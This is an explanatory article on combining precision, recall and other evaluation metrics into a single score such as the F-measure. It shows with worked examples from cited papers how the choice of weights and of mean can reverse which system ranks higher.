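# Combining evaluation metrics into one score: hidden trade-offs, and how to test whether a comparison survives a change of weights

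## What do precision, recall and a combined score tell you?

In machine learning and information retrieval (the study of search systems), people evaluate a system by running it on problems with known right answers and measuring how close its output comes to those answers. Each problem is a test case, such as an object to classify or a query to answer. A metric is a number that measures one aspect of the system's performance, and higher is better unless stated otherwise. Most systems have several aspects worth measuring. A search engine, for example, can return many irrelevant results or miss most of what the user wanted, and each failing has its own metric. People who want to rank systems usually prefer a single number, so they compute a combined score from the metrics and compare systems on that.

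In the simplest case, a classifier separates a positive class that somebody wants to find, such as patients with cancer or fraudulent card payments, from a negative class of everything else. A positive object is a true positive if the classifier selects it and a false negative, or miss, if it doesn't. A negative object is a false positive, or false alarm, if the classifier selects it and a true negative if it doesn't.

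Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, compare classifiers on 1,000 objects, of which 300 are positive and 700 negative. Two of them, labelled A and B here, have these counts:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 195 | 280 |
| False positives (FP) | 12 | 148 |
| False negatives (FN) | 105 | 20 |
| True negatives (TN) | 688 | 552 |

Precision is the share of selected objects that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Classifier A selected 195 + 12 = 207 objects, so its precision is 195 / 207 = 0.942. Classifier B selected 280 + 148 = 428 objects, so its precision is 280 / 428 = 0.654.

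Recall is the share of the positive objects that the classifier selected, TP / (TP + FN). There are 300 positive objects, so A has a recall of 195 / 300 = 0.650 and B has a recall of 280 / 300 = 0.933.

Precision estimates the chance that an object the classifier selects is positive, and recall estimates the chance that the classifier selects a positive object. If the positives are cancer patients, a person flagged by A has about a 94% chance of having cancer, but A misses more than a third of the patients. B misses one in fifteen, but about a third of the people it flags are healthy.

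Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a single number, but when positives are rare it can be high even for a classifier that finds none of them. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2009), in the textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval*, point out that normally over 99.9% of the documents in a collection are irrelevant to a given query, so a search engine that returns nothing has an accuracy above 99.9%. In the running example, accuracy is (195 + 688) / 1,000 = 0.883 for A and 0.832 for B, but even a classifier that selects nothing has an accuracy of 0.700, with a recall of zero.

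Precision and recall avoid this because neither formula includes true negatives. If someone added 10,000 easy negatives to the test and both classifiers rejected them all, accuracy would rise sharply, but precision and recall would not change. That suits search, where the number of irrelevant pages left out doesn't matter. It suits medicine less well because, as Christen and colleagues note, a correct all-clear matters a good deal to a healthy patient. They recommend combining precision and recall only where errors on the negative class are irrelevant.

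### Why the two metrics pull apart

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on who is using the system. Manning and colleagues contrast web surfers with paralegals and intelligence analysts. Web surfers want every result on the first page to be relevant, but have no interest in seeing all the relevant pages. Paralegals and intelligence analysts want recall to be as high as possible and will accept fairly low precision to get it.

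A system can usually trade precision for recall, or the reverse. Many classifiers compute a score for each object and select the objects whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold selects more objects, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision can move either way, but in a good system it usually falls as the selection grows. A classifier that selects all 1,000 objects has a recall of 1 and a precision of 300 / 1,000 = 0.300, but it doesn't distinguish between the objects at all.

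When the test cases are queries, each query has its own precision and recall, and the evaluator has to combine them. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, describes two ways to do this. Micro-evaluation pools the counts from all queries and then divides. Macro-evaluation averages the precision values of the separate queries at matched levels of recall. In one of his examples, a system returns 266 documents for one query, 80 of them relevant, and 180 documents for another, 72 of them relevant. The pooled precision is 152 / 446 = 0.341, while a plain average of the two precisions, 0.301 and 0.400, is 0.350. The gap is small here, but pooling gives more weight to queries with long result lists, while averaging by query gives every query the same weight, so even a single metric can involve a choice of weights.

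### From two numbers to one

A weight is the number that sets how much a metric counts in a combined score. Weights are positive or zero and sum to 1, so with two metrics one weight is enough. Let α be the weight on precision P; the weight on recall R is then 1 − α. The most obvious combination is the weighted arithmetic mean:

M = αP + (1 − α)R

With α = 0.5, A scores (0.942 + 0.650) / 2 = 0.796 and B scores (0.654 + 0.933) / 2 = 0.794, so A is slightly ahead.

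The more common choice is the F-measure, the weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, which grew out of an effectiveness measure that Van Rijsbergen derived in the 1970s. A harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the numbers and then takes the reciprocal of the result:

F = 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R)

This formula gives precision at α = 1 and recall at α = 0. At α = 0.5 it gives 2PR / (P + R), which is called F1. In terms of counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For A that is 390 / (390 + 12 + 105) = 390 / 507 = 0.769, and for B it is 560 / (560 + 148 + 20) = 560 / 728 = 0.769. Both fractions equal 10/13, so the tie is exact.

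The usual argument for the harmonic mean is that it lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers when they differ greatly. The classifier that selects everything has a respectable-looking arithmetic mean of (0.300 + 1) / 2 = 0.650, but its F1 is 0.462. Manning and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one document in 10,000 is relevant. Returning the whole collection then gives an arithmetic mean of about 50% and a harmonic mean of 0.02%.

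Many papers write the F-measure with a different parameter, β, in place of α. The conversion is

β² = (1 − α)/α, or equivalently α = 1/(1 + β²)

Substituting the second expression into the formula for F gives

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The name F1 comes from this notation: it is the F-measure with β = 1. A β above 1 puts the emphasis on recall and a β below 1 puts it on precision. The square is easy to overlook. F2 does not put twice as much weight on recall as on precision in the harmonic mean; it puts 0.8 on recall and 0.2 on precision, a ratio of four to one. The three versions in most frequent use give the following results for the two classifiers:

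| Score | β² | α (weight on precision) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.696 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| F2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.860 |

A is far ahead under F0.5, B is far ahead under F2, and they tie under F1. A weight at which two systems tie and the winner changes is called a crossover weight. For this pair, it is exactly α = 0.5 under the F-measure. Under the arithmetic mean it is about 0.496, which is why A came out slightly ahead with equal weights.

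### What the single number leaves out

An F1 of 0.769 is compatible with a wide range of behaviour. Both classifiers work on the same 300 positives, so TP + FN = 300 and the formula becomes F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + 300). Setting this equal to 10/13 and solving gives

FP = 1.6 × TP − 300

Every classifier whose counts satisfy this equation has the same F1. One of them finds 190 positives with only 4 false positives, for a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.633. Another finds all 300 with 180 false positives, for a precision of 0.625 and a recall of 1. A and B are also on this line. B has 85 more true positives than A and 136 more false positives, so treating them as equally good means accepting 1.6 more false positives for each additional true positive. That trade looks very good in a cancer clinic, where a false positive might lead to a second scan and a missed case might lead to a death.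 A court that uses the classifier to pick suspects would presumably reject it.

Christen and colleagues call precision and recall representational measures, meaning that they correspond to something real about the classifier, as height does about a person. They call the F-measure a pragmatic measure, closer to a student's grade point average, because it is a handy summary but not itself the probability of anything. They therefore advise researchers never to report F without precision and recall. That seems right, and it adds only two columns to a table. But to choose between A and B, a reader with all three numbers still needs some view on how much precision is worth how much recall.

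### Purity and inverse purity

The same problem arises in clustering, where a system groups items and there is no fixed positive class. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2014) uses a task in which a search for a name such as "John Smith" returns about a hundred web pages, and the system has to group them by person. Human judges have already grouped the pages correctly, and their groups are called categories.

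Purity is the counterpart of precision. For each cluster that the system made, take the category with the most items in it and count those items; add up the counts and divide by the total number of items N:

Purity = (1/N) × Σ over clusters of (largest number of items from one category)

Inverse purity is the counterpart of recall, with the roles swapped. For each category, find the cluster that holds most of it and count the items of the category in that cluster:

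Inverse purity = (1/N) × Σ over categories of (largest number of items in one cluster)

Purity falls when a cluster mixes categories, and inverse purity falls when a category is spread over several clusters. *Evaluation of clustering* (2008), from the same textbook as the chapter by Manning and colleagues, gives an example with 17 items from three categories, grouped into three clusters. The largest category in each cluster has 5, 4 and 3 items respectively, so purity is 12 / 17 = 0.71. Inverse purity is also 0.71 here, because those same 5, 4 and 3 items are the most that each category has in any one cluster.

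Each metric has a trivial output that maximises it. If a system puts every item in a cluster of its own, no cluster can mix categories and purity is 1. If it puts everything in a single cluster, no category can be split and inverse purity is 1. Neither output requires looking at the items at all. On the 17 items, where the largest category has 8 members, the results are:

| Output | Purity | Inverse purity | F with α = 0.5 |
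|---|---|---|---|
| The three clusters of the example | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One cluster per item | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| One cluster for everything | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

F uses the same formula as before, with purity in place of precision and inverse purity in place of recall. Both trivial outputs score lower than the real clustering, as they should, although the single big cluster is not far behind. Clustering systems also have a setting that controls when they stop merging groups, and changing it raises one metric and lowers the other, much as changing a classifier's threshold does.

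### When the metrics disagree

If one system is at least as good as another on every metric and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and no choice of α can rank it lower. Neither A nor B dominates the other, which is not unusual. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, observe that ranking systems by precision and ranking them by recall often give partly contradictory orders. They also estimate that about 10% of the papers accepted at CVPR 2025, a leading computer-vision conference, mention or use F1.

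For such pairs, Van Rijsbergen conceded that there is "no absolute sense" in which one combination of precision and recall is better than another. A combined score adds an assumption about how much recall is worth a given loss of precision, and that assumption has to come from outside the test data. According to Amigó and colleagues, most authors set α = 0.5 as an agnostic choice and give no further justification.

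Whether the choice of weight α matters depends on the comparison. Researchers already use significance tests to check whether a difference between two systems is an artefact of the particular test cases. Similarly, when one system does better on one metric and worse on another, Amigó and colleagues ask whether a different α would change which one gets the higher combined score.

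## What weight does the F-measure assume, and why that one?

Van Rijsbergen first published the formula behind the F-measure in a 1974 journal article, and he reprinted the argument with little change in *Evaluation*. His version was a measure of effectiveness, E, on which lower is better:

E = 1 − 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R)

The F-measure is 1 − E. With α = 0.5, E is the number of documents that are relevant or retrieved but not both, divided by the sum of the sizes of the relevant and retrieved sets. Classifier A from the previous section, with 105 misses and 12 false positives, has an E of 117 / (300 + 207) = 0.231, so its F1 is 0.769.

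One of the first uses of the F-measure outside information retrieval was at the Fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4) in 1992. The systems evaluated there read messages about terrorist incidents and filled in templates with details such as the perpetrator and the target. Chinchor (1992), in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, explains that the systems were hard to rank because recall and precision were often equally important but negatively correlated. She argues for the formula on the grounds that a system with 50% on both metrics should beat one with 20% recall and 80% precision. F1 gives them 0.50 and 0.32, while the arithmetic mean gives both 0.50.

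The MUC-4 score reports gave F at β = 0.5, 1 and 2. In the sample report that Chinchor prints, the three values are 69.2, 69.5 and 69.8, so the weight hardly mattered there. Later users mostly dropped β = 0.5 and 2. Christen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of work on imbalanced data, which found that most papers using the F-measure set β = 1. MUC-5, the conference after MUC-4, made error rates its official metrics and kept recall and precision only as unofficial ones, according to *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor and Sundheim, 1993).

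The name "F-measure" seems to be an accident. In an account that Sasaki heard from the researcher David Lewis and published in 2007, MUC-4 took the letter from a different function F in Van Rijsbergen's book. Christen and colleagues repeat this account. In the book's chapter on evaluation, F is the general rule for combining the two metrics. The final form of that rule is E, so a high F there would mean a poor system.

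### The argument from conjoint measurement

With a pair of scales, anyone can establish which of two objects is heavier before there is any unit of mass. Precision and recall offer no such test, because nothing in the data settles whether (0.9, 0.3) is better or worse than (0.5, 0.6). Van Rijsbergen's answer was to postulate an ordering and state openly what he assumed about it. He borrowed the tools from conjoint measurement, a theory of how to build a numerical scale for something that depends on two factors, given only an ordering of their combinations. His conditions, in plain words, are these:

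- Any two pairs of precision and recall are comparable, and the comparisons are consistent: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- The metrics contribute independently. If one precision value is better than another at some level of recall, it is at least as good at every level of recall.
- Trades add up (the Thomsen condition). Suppose a rise in recall from 0.3 to 0.4 offsets a fall in precision from 0.7 to 0.6, and a rise in recall from 0.4 to 0.5 offsets a fall in precision from 0.8 to 0.7. Then a rise in recall from 0.3 to 0.5 offsets a fall in precision from 0.8 to 0.6.
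- There are no gaps. If one level of recall makes a system better than its rival and another makes it worse, some level in between makes them equal.
- Both metrics matter, so a change in either one alone can change effectiveness.
- No difference on a metric is infinitely large compared with another, so enough small steps add up to any big one.

If an ordering meets these conditions, a theorem guarantees that there are functions Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that the better pair of recall R and precision P is always the one with the higher sum Φ₁(R) + Φ₂(P). The theorem doesn't determine the shape of these functions. If they multiply recall and precision by weights, the result is the weighted arithmetic mean. Logarithms give the geometric mean, and negative reciprocals give the harmonic mean. All three meet the conditions when precision and recall are above zero.

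Van Rijsbergen narrowed the choice with an assumption about users that he called decreasing marginal effectiveness. A user may be willing to give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but unwilling to make the same trade a second time. On a plot of precision against recall, a curve through equally good pairs of values therefore bulges towards the origin. That rules out the arithmetic mean, whose curves are straight lines.

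Van Rijsbergen's model does not rule out the geometric mean, as Christen and colleagues point out, and they conclude that the choice of the reciprocal seems arbitrary. Van Rijsbergen had already written that his model does not lead to a unique measure. He chose the reciprocals because they meet his conditions, are easy to interpret and include two earlier measures, by Heine and by Vickery, as special cases. These are reasonable grounds for picking a convenient formula, but they provide little evidence of what users want.

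Christen and colleagues say it is misleading to defend the harmonic mean, as people sometimes do, as the natural way to average rates. The reciprocal of precision is the number of objects selected per true positive, and the reciprocal of recall is the number of positive objects per true positive. For classifier A these are 1.06 and 1.54. Their average is 1.30, and 1 / 1.30 gives the familiar F-measure of 0.769, but the reason for averaging these two numbers is no more obvious than the reason for averaging precision and recall.

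### What β means

Van Rijsbergen wanted a parameter β for a user who "attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision". To make this exact, he looked for the point at which a small gain in recall and an equal gain in precision do the same amount of good. The F-measure's response to a small change in each metric is

∂F/∂P = αF² / P²

∂F/∂R = (1 − α)F² / R²

Dividing the second by the first gives the exchange rate, the number of points of precision that one point of recall is worth:

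exchange rate = ((1 − α)/α) × (P/R)² = β² × (P/R)²

This rate equals 1 when R = βP. The chapter prints the condition inverted, as P/R = β, but its own formula for E gives R/P = β, as does the derivation on Baeldung, a tutorial site. The condition explains the square in β² = (1 − α)/α. Under F2, a point of recall and a point of precision count equally only when recall is twice precision. When the two are equal, a point of recall counts four times as much as a point of precision, which matches the ratio of the weights.

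F1 has β = 1, so its exchange rate is (P/R)². This rate differs for almost every system, and precision and recall count equally only when they are equal. At P = 0.9 and R = 0.3, the rate is 3² = 9, so a very small gain in recall offsets a loss of precision nine times as large. The rate drops as recall rises, so a full point of recall makes up for about eight points of precision. The rate is 2.10 for classifier A, which has high precision and low recall, and 0.49 for classifier B.

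The other means have their own exchange rates. With α = 0.5, they compare as follows:

| Combination | What it adds up | Points of precision per point of recall | At P = 0.9, R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | P and R | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | log P and log R | P/R | 3 |
| Harmonic mean (F1) | −1/P and −1/R | (P/R)² | 9 |
| Mean based on squared reciprocals | −1/P² and −1/R² | (P/R)³ | 27 |

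Every row except the first satisfies decreasing marginal effectiveness. Choosing the harmonic mean amounts to choosing the exponent 2, and neither Van Rijsbergen nor Chinchor gives evidence about users that favours 2 over 1 or 3.

The exponent protects against lopsided systems. F can never exceed R / (1 − α) or P / α, so at α = 0.5 a system with a recall of 0.05 can't score above 0.10, however precise it is. Amigó and colleagues attribute this protection to decreasing marginal effectiveness, but they also found that F is still very sensitive to small changes in α when the systems are less extreme. The protection also weakens when α is near 0 or 1. At α = 0.95, for example, a system with perfect precision and a recall of 0.05 scores 0.51.

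### The exchange rate in errors

Points of precision and recall are awkward units, because finding one more positive object raises both metrics at once. It is often clearer to count errors. On a test set with n positive objects,

F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + n)

Call the denominator D. Turning one miss into a true positive raises F1 by about (2 − F1)/D, and adding one false positive lowers it by about F1/D. Dividing one by the other, a miss costs as much as

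2/F1 − 1 false positives.

At an F1 of 0.769, one missed case counts as much as 1.6 false alarms, the rate at which classifiers A and B tied in the previous section. The rate is 3 at an F1 of 0.5 and about 1.2 at 0.9. The two errors count equally only for a perfect classifier. Suppose a hospital improves its cancer detector from an F1 of 0.5 to 0.9. The weight of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm then falls by more than half, although nothing about the disease or the treatment has changed.

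The rate also determines which objects are worth selecting. Selecting one more object raises F1 if its chance of being positive is above F1/2. A system with an F1 of 0.5 can raise its score by flagging anyone with more than a 25% chance of having the disease, but at an F1 of 0.9 the chance must be above 45%. For other values of β, a miss counts as much as (1 + β²)/F − 1 false positives, which approaches β² as F approaches 1.

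Counting errors also gives the harmonic mean a better defence than the axioms do. All classifiers with the same F1 on the same test set have the same price for a miss. This is not true of the other means:

| Combination, α = 0.5 | Score of A | Score of B | False positives per miss, at A | False positives per miss, at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Geometric mean | 0.783 | 0.781 | 1.12 | 2.06 |
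| Harmonic mean (F1) | 0.769 | 0.769 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

A and B have almost the same score in every row. But under the arithmetic and geometric means, B can add more false positives than A for each extra patient it finds without lowering its score, even though it already has 148 to A's 12. It is hard to think of a user who becomes more tolerant of false alarms as their number grows.

Piérard and colleagues also support the harmonic mean with a formal argument. They found that the F-measure satisfies, for every β, a set of axioms that any meaningful ranking of classifiers should satisfy, whereas the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall do not. The axioms therefore distinguish the harmonic mean from the geometric mean, which Van Rijsbergen's conditions could not do, but they don't determine which β to use.

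Their results on that question count against the default. They call a ranking balanced if it is equally far from the ranking by precision and the ranking by recall, where distance is the number of swaps between neighbouring systems needed to turn one ranking into the other. They looked at about 60 methods for separating moving objects from the background in 53 videos. The β that gave a balanced ranking ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 across the videos, and fell between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of the 53. Where precision and recall disagreed about a pair of methods, F1 agreed with the balanced ranking about 78% of the time on average.

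This sense of "equal weight" differs from the earlier one. The balanced β depends on which systems are ranked, so adding a system can change it, even though a user's needs presumably stay the same. The result shows that F1 is not a neutral midpoint between two rankings, but it isn't a reason to prefer the midpoint.

### Weights that depend on the system

Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, raise a more basic objection. Data linkage is the task of finding records in different databases that refer to the same person or thing, and researchers there routinely compare methods by F1. Hand and Christen show that F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean:

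F1 = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = P / (P + R)

The weight on recall, p, depends on the results of the method being evaluated. In the later review by Christen and colleagues, p is 0.592 for classifier A and 0.412 for classifier B. Seen this way, comparing the two by F1 gives recall more weight than precision for A and less for B. Christen and colleagues liken this to measuring with an elastic ruler. They say nobody would call recall twice as important as precision for a neural network but half as important for a random forest.

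The review's algebra is right, but its weights understate how much more A's F1 responds to recall than to precision. The review measures the importance of recall relative to precision as p / (1 − p), which equals P/R, or 1.45 for A. But p changes when recall changes, and including that change gives the rate derived above, (P/R)², which is 2.10 for A.

How much the objection matters depends on whether you accept decreasing marginal effectiveness. If recall is more valuable when there is little of it, then its weight should change with the results, and any formula that reflects this will have varying weights when rewritten as an arithmetic mean. The comparison with neural networks and random forests is also a little unfair, since two methods with the same precision and recall always get the same weights, whatever their type. The objection is still valid as a complaint about transparency, because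 a researcher who reports F1 has accepted a particular schedule of changing weights, usually without knowing it.

Hand and Christen propose setting each method's threshold so that all methods select the same number of objects, which makes F1 weight precision and recall identically for every method. On a given test set, the methods can then differ only in how many of the selected objects are correct, and the one with more correct objects has both higher precision and higher recall. The comparison is fair because it no longer involves a trade-off between precision and recall, but for the same reason F1 adds nothing to it.

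The review also suggests choosing a fixed weight w and computing wR + (1 − w)P, with w = 0.5 by convention when there is no reason to choose another value. This keeps the exchange rate between precision and recall constant in points, but not in errors, as the 0.79 and 2.71 in the table above show. Since harm usually comes from individual errors, such as a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy, it isn't clear that the fixed weight gives the more consistent measure.

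### True negatives and the meaning of the number

Critics also object that F leaves out true negatives. This matters less than it sounds on a single test set, because the number of negatives is fixed and each additional false positive means one fewer true negative. But F doesn't account for the total number of negatives. Classifier B wrongly flags 148 of 700 healthy people, or 21%. If it wrongly flagged 148 of 70,000, the rate would be 0.2%, but F1 would still be 0.769. Anyone deciding whether to screen a whole population would want to know that rate.

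For some tasks the number of negatives has no useful meaning. *F-measure versus accuracy* (2007), a post on a language-processing blog, gives the example of a program that finds names in text. It makes sense to ask someone to find the names, but not to find the non-names. The post recommends F as a reasonable heuristic for such tasks when no better metric is available. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in _F*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure_, accept the same defence for search, fraud detection and data linkage, but not for medical diagnosis.

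Their paper mainly addresses the complaint that F1, unlike precision and recall, does not correspond to anything real. A simple transformation fixes this:

F* = F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F* is the share of correctly selected objects among all those that are positive, selected or both. For classifiers A and B it is 0.625, so of every eight objects that had cancer or were flagged, five had cancer and were flagged. In other fields it is called the Jaccard coefficient or intersection over union. Heine's measure, which Van Rijsbergen listed among his special cases in the 1970s, equals 1 − F*.

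Because F* rises whenever F1 rises, the two always rank systems in the same order on a single test set. Hand and colleagues illustrate this with four classifiers on three public datasets, where the classifiers' F1 curves cross each other at the same thresholds as their F* curves. Averages over several test sets can rank systems differently. A system with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.30 on two test sets has a lower average F1 than one that scores 0.62 on both (0.60 against 0.62), but a higher average F* (0.50 against 0.45).

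F* gives the score a meaning, but it weighs misses against false positives just as F1 does. Under F1, one miss counts as much as 2/F1 − 1 false positives, which is exactly 1/F*. At an F* of 0.625 that is again 1.6, so a user who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms has no more reason to rank by F* than by F1.

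## How can a combined score rise while one of its metrics gets worse?

A combined score rises whenever the gain on one metric is worth more, at the score's exchange rate, than the loss on another. For F1, the condition is easiest to see in terms of errors. Suppose a system selects an extra batch of objects, and a share q of them are correct. Recall rises as long as any of them are correct. Precision falls if q is below the system's previous precision P, because the new selections are less accurate than the old ones. F1 rises if q is above F1/2, the same limit that applied to a single object in the previous section. So F1 and recall rise while precision falls for any batch with

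F1/2 < q < P

Adding predictions to a system's output raises F1 but lowers precision when the fraction of them that are correct is between F1/2 and the system's current precision, P. This range always exists because F1/2 equals P × R/(P + R), where R is recall, and is therefore less than P. For a system with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.55, the range is 0.31 to 0.73.

Conversely, dropping selections raises F1 and precision if the fraction of them that are correct is below F1/2, but recall falls if any are correct. *Confidence Measure for Word Alignment* (Huang, 2009) gives an example from word alignment, the task of linking each word in a sentence to the word that translates it in another language. Huang filtered low-confidence links out of the output of an aligner called ME on 512 Chinese-English sentence pairs. The filter removed 1,661 links, of which 1,320 were wrong. Only 21%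 were correct, against an F1/2 of 35%, so F1 rose from 69.3% to 70.6%. Precision rose from 72.7% to 78.1%, and recall fell from 66.2% to 64.4%.

### Four comparisons from 2009

Amigó and colleagues collected four cases from the 2009 proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language processing. In each paper, the system with the best F was worse than its baseline on one metric. The systems are long out of date, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair. All figures are percentages, with the baseline first:

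| Task | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alignment | 72.76 → 69.19 | 54.82 → 72.49 | 62.5 → 70.8 |
| Answering questions about opinions | 10.9 → 10.2 | 21.6 → 25.6 | 17.2 → 20.5 |
| Finding sentences that express opinions (sentiment analysis) | 30.5 → 34.9 | 86.6 → 71.9 | 45.1 → 47.0 |
| Learning which terms refer to which topics | 54 → 47 | 19 → 35 | 28 → 40 |

The second row shows F3, averaged over questions. F1 computed from the same precision and recall is nearly equal for the two systems, at 14.5 for the baseline and 14.6 for the new system.

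Amigó and colleagues chose these cases to make a point, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. The trade-offs also depend on the choice of baseline. In two of the papers, the trade-off disappears in the most important comparison, which is with a stronger rival than the one in the table. The question-answering system beat its stronger rival (precision 7.9, recall 23.5) on both metrics. In the last row, the baseline uses no added terms. The strongest rival, which used a hand-built dictionary of word relations called WordNet, had a precision of 47 and a recall of 30. The new system matched that precision and had higher recall.

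### The weight at which the winner changes

Whether a loss on one metric should worry a reader depends on how far the weight has to move before the other system wins. Suppose the new system has lower precision and higher recall than the baseline. The two have the same F when the weighted averages of their reciprocals are equal:

α/P_new + (1 − α)/R_new = α/P_base + (1 − α)/R_base

Let p be the absolute difference between the two values of 1/P, and r the absolute difference between the two values of 1/R. The equation becomes αp = (1 − α)r, and the crossover weight is

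α* = r / (p + r)

The new system has the higher F for every α below α*. If it has instead gained precision and lost recall, the formula for α* is the same, but the new system has the higher F above α*. The formula applies only when one system has higher precision and the other has higher recall.

For word alignment, the calculation is

p = 1/0.6919 − 1/0.7276 = 0.071

r = 1/0.5482 − 1/0.7249 = 0.445

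α* = 0.445 / (0.071 + 0.445) = 0.86

The new system, which combines the links of three aligners, beats the baseline unless precision has more than 86% of the weight. It leads by 69.8 to 68.3 even on F0.5, which gives precision 80% of the weight. It scores higher because, for every 1,000 links in the correct alignment, it finds about 177 more correct links than the baseline and adds about 118 wrong ones. These figures assume that the percentages come from pooled counts.

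The comparison with ME, the best of the three aligners, is closer. Huang makes this comparison and reports the loss of precision. In the table, ME has a precision of 72.66 and a recall of 66.17, which puts the crossover weight at 0.66. Under F0.5, ME beats the combined system by 71.3 to 69.8. Huang's text instead gives ME a precision of 73.6 and a recall of 65.4. Both pairs have an F1 of 69.3, so the discrepancy is not visible from F1 alone.

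For word alignment, there is some evidence about which weight to use. Researchers wanted alignments mainly to build translation systems, so Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, looked for the α at which F best predicted BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. They made alignments of varying quality and built a translation system from each. The best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.4 for French, Arabic and Romanian. On one French dataset, F accounted for 67% of the variation in BLEU at α = 0.5 and 85% at α = 0.4. Both crossover weights above, 0.86 and 0.66, are well outside the 0.1 to 0.4 range, so Huang's combined system looks like a real improvement for translation, although Fraser and Marcu did not test Chinese.

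Huang's filter, which raises precision but lowers recall, does less well in their range of α. Its crossover weight on the Chinese data is 0.31, so at α = 0.1 or 0.2 the filtered alignment scores lower than the original. But Huang also ran translation systems on filtered alignments, for two kinds of text in each of Chinese and Arabic, and the results improved slightly in all four cases. Huang measured this with another combined score, the average of BLEU and an edit rate (the number of corrections a translation needs, with the sign reversed so that higher is better). In two of the four cases BLEU fell, and the score rose only because the edit rate improved by more. So the evidence for a low α is decent, but it may not apply to every translation system.

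### When the type of mean decides

The sentiment example is less certain. In *Discovering the Discriminative Views*, Kim, Li and Lee (2009) tested ways of weighting words to find opinionated sentences in newspaper articles. Their best system gained 4.4 points of precision over the baseline but lost 14.7 points of recall. Amigó and colleagues describe the loss as five points, but their own table agrees with the original paper.

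With p at 0.413 and r at 0.236, α* is 0.36, and the new system has the higher F only when α is above that. It scores higher on F1, 47.0 to 45.1, but the baseline scores higher on F2 (α = 0.2), 63.3 to 59.3. F2 is commonly used, so reversing the result doesn't require an unusual weighting.

The result can also change with α fixed at 0.5. The weighted arithmetic mean has its own crossover weight, which comes from setting αP + (1 − α)R equal for the two systems:

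α* = |ΔR| / (|ΔP| + |ΔR|)

ΔP and ΔR are the differences in precision and recall. For the sentiment systems this gives 14.7 / (4.4 + 14.7) = 0.77. For any α between 0.36 and 0.77, the baseline has the higher arithmetic mean and the new system has the higher F. Equal weights fall inside that gap:

| Mean, α = 0.5 | Baseline | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 58.55 | 53.4 |
| Geometric | 51.4 | 50.1 |
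| Harmonic (F1) | 45.1 | 47.0 |

If the percentages come from pooled counts, the baseline finds 866 of every 1,000 opinionated sentences and wrongly selects about 1,970 others. The new system finds 719 and wrongly selects about 1,340. It therefore misses 147 more sentences but makes about 630 fewer false alarms, or 4.3 fewer for each extra miss. This raises F1, in which one miss weighs as much as 3.3 to 3.4 false alarms at this level of performance, but lowers the arithmetic mean, in which one miss weighs as much as roughly 8 to 12. An analyst who checks every selected sentence by hand may well prefer the new system, while one who needs a complete record of criticism may not.

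Kim and colleagues' own results also contain a trade-off that doesn't show in F1. Their system and a simpler version of it both have an F1 of 0.470, but the simpler version has higher recall (80.7% compared with 71.9%) and lower precision (33.1% compared with 34.9%). Kim and colleagues tuned the systems' parameters for F on an earlier dataset, so some of the lost recall may come from the tuning.

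The two means have different crossover weights in the other three cases as well, but both put the new system ahead at equal weights:

| Task | New system has higher F when α is | New system has higher arithmetic mean when α is |
|---|---|---|
| Word alignment | below 0.86 | below 0.83 |
| Opinion questions | below 0.53 | below 0.85 |
| Sentiment analysis | above 0.36 | above 0.77 |
| Terms and topics | below 0.90 | below 0.70 |

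The values for opinion questions are approximate, because they come from precision and recall averaged over questions.

### A top score with a zero on the critical metric

In these examples the losing metric fell by a few points, and never by more than 15. With an arithmetic mean it can fall to zero. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves this for systems that read invoices and bank statements, where a dropped minus sign matters far more than a misspelt word. Lonkar calls the result compensatory masking.

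Any weighted arithmetic mean of two or more metrics, all with positive weights, can rank one system above another that is better on a critical metric. Suppose each metric lies between 0 and 1, the weights sum to 1, and the critical metric has weight w. If system A scores 0 on the critical metric and 1 on all the others, its combined score is 1 − w. If system B scores b on every metric, its combined score is b. For any b between 0 and 1 − w, A ranks above B, although B is better on the critical metric.

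When the combined score is a weighted average, a system can fail one metric completely and still beat a system that does better on that metric, whatever positive weights are used. Suppose four metrics have equal weight. System A gets every payment amount wrong and everything else right, so it scores 0.75 and beats system B, which scores 0.74 on all four metrics. Raising the weight on payment amounts to 0.9 lowers A's score to 0.1, so A now loses to B, but it still beats a system that scores 0.09 on every metric.

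The harmonic mean prevents the extreme case, because a zero on any metric with a positive weight makes the whole score zero. But high scores on some metrics can still make up for a low, nonzero score on another. With the same four equal weights, a system that scores 0.5 on payment amounts and 1 on the other three metrics has a harmonic mean of 0.8, so it ranks above a system that scores 0.79 on all four.

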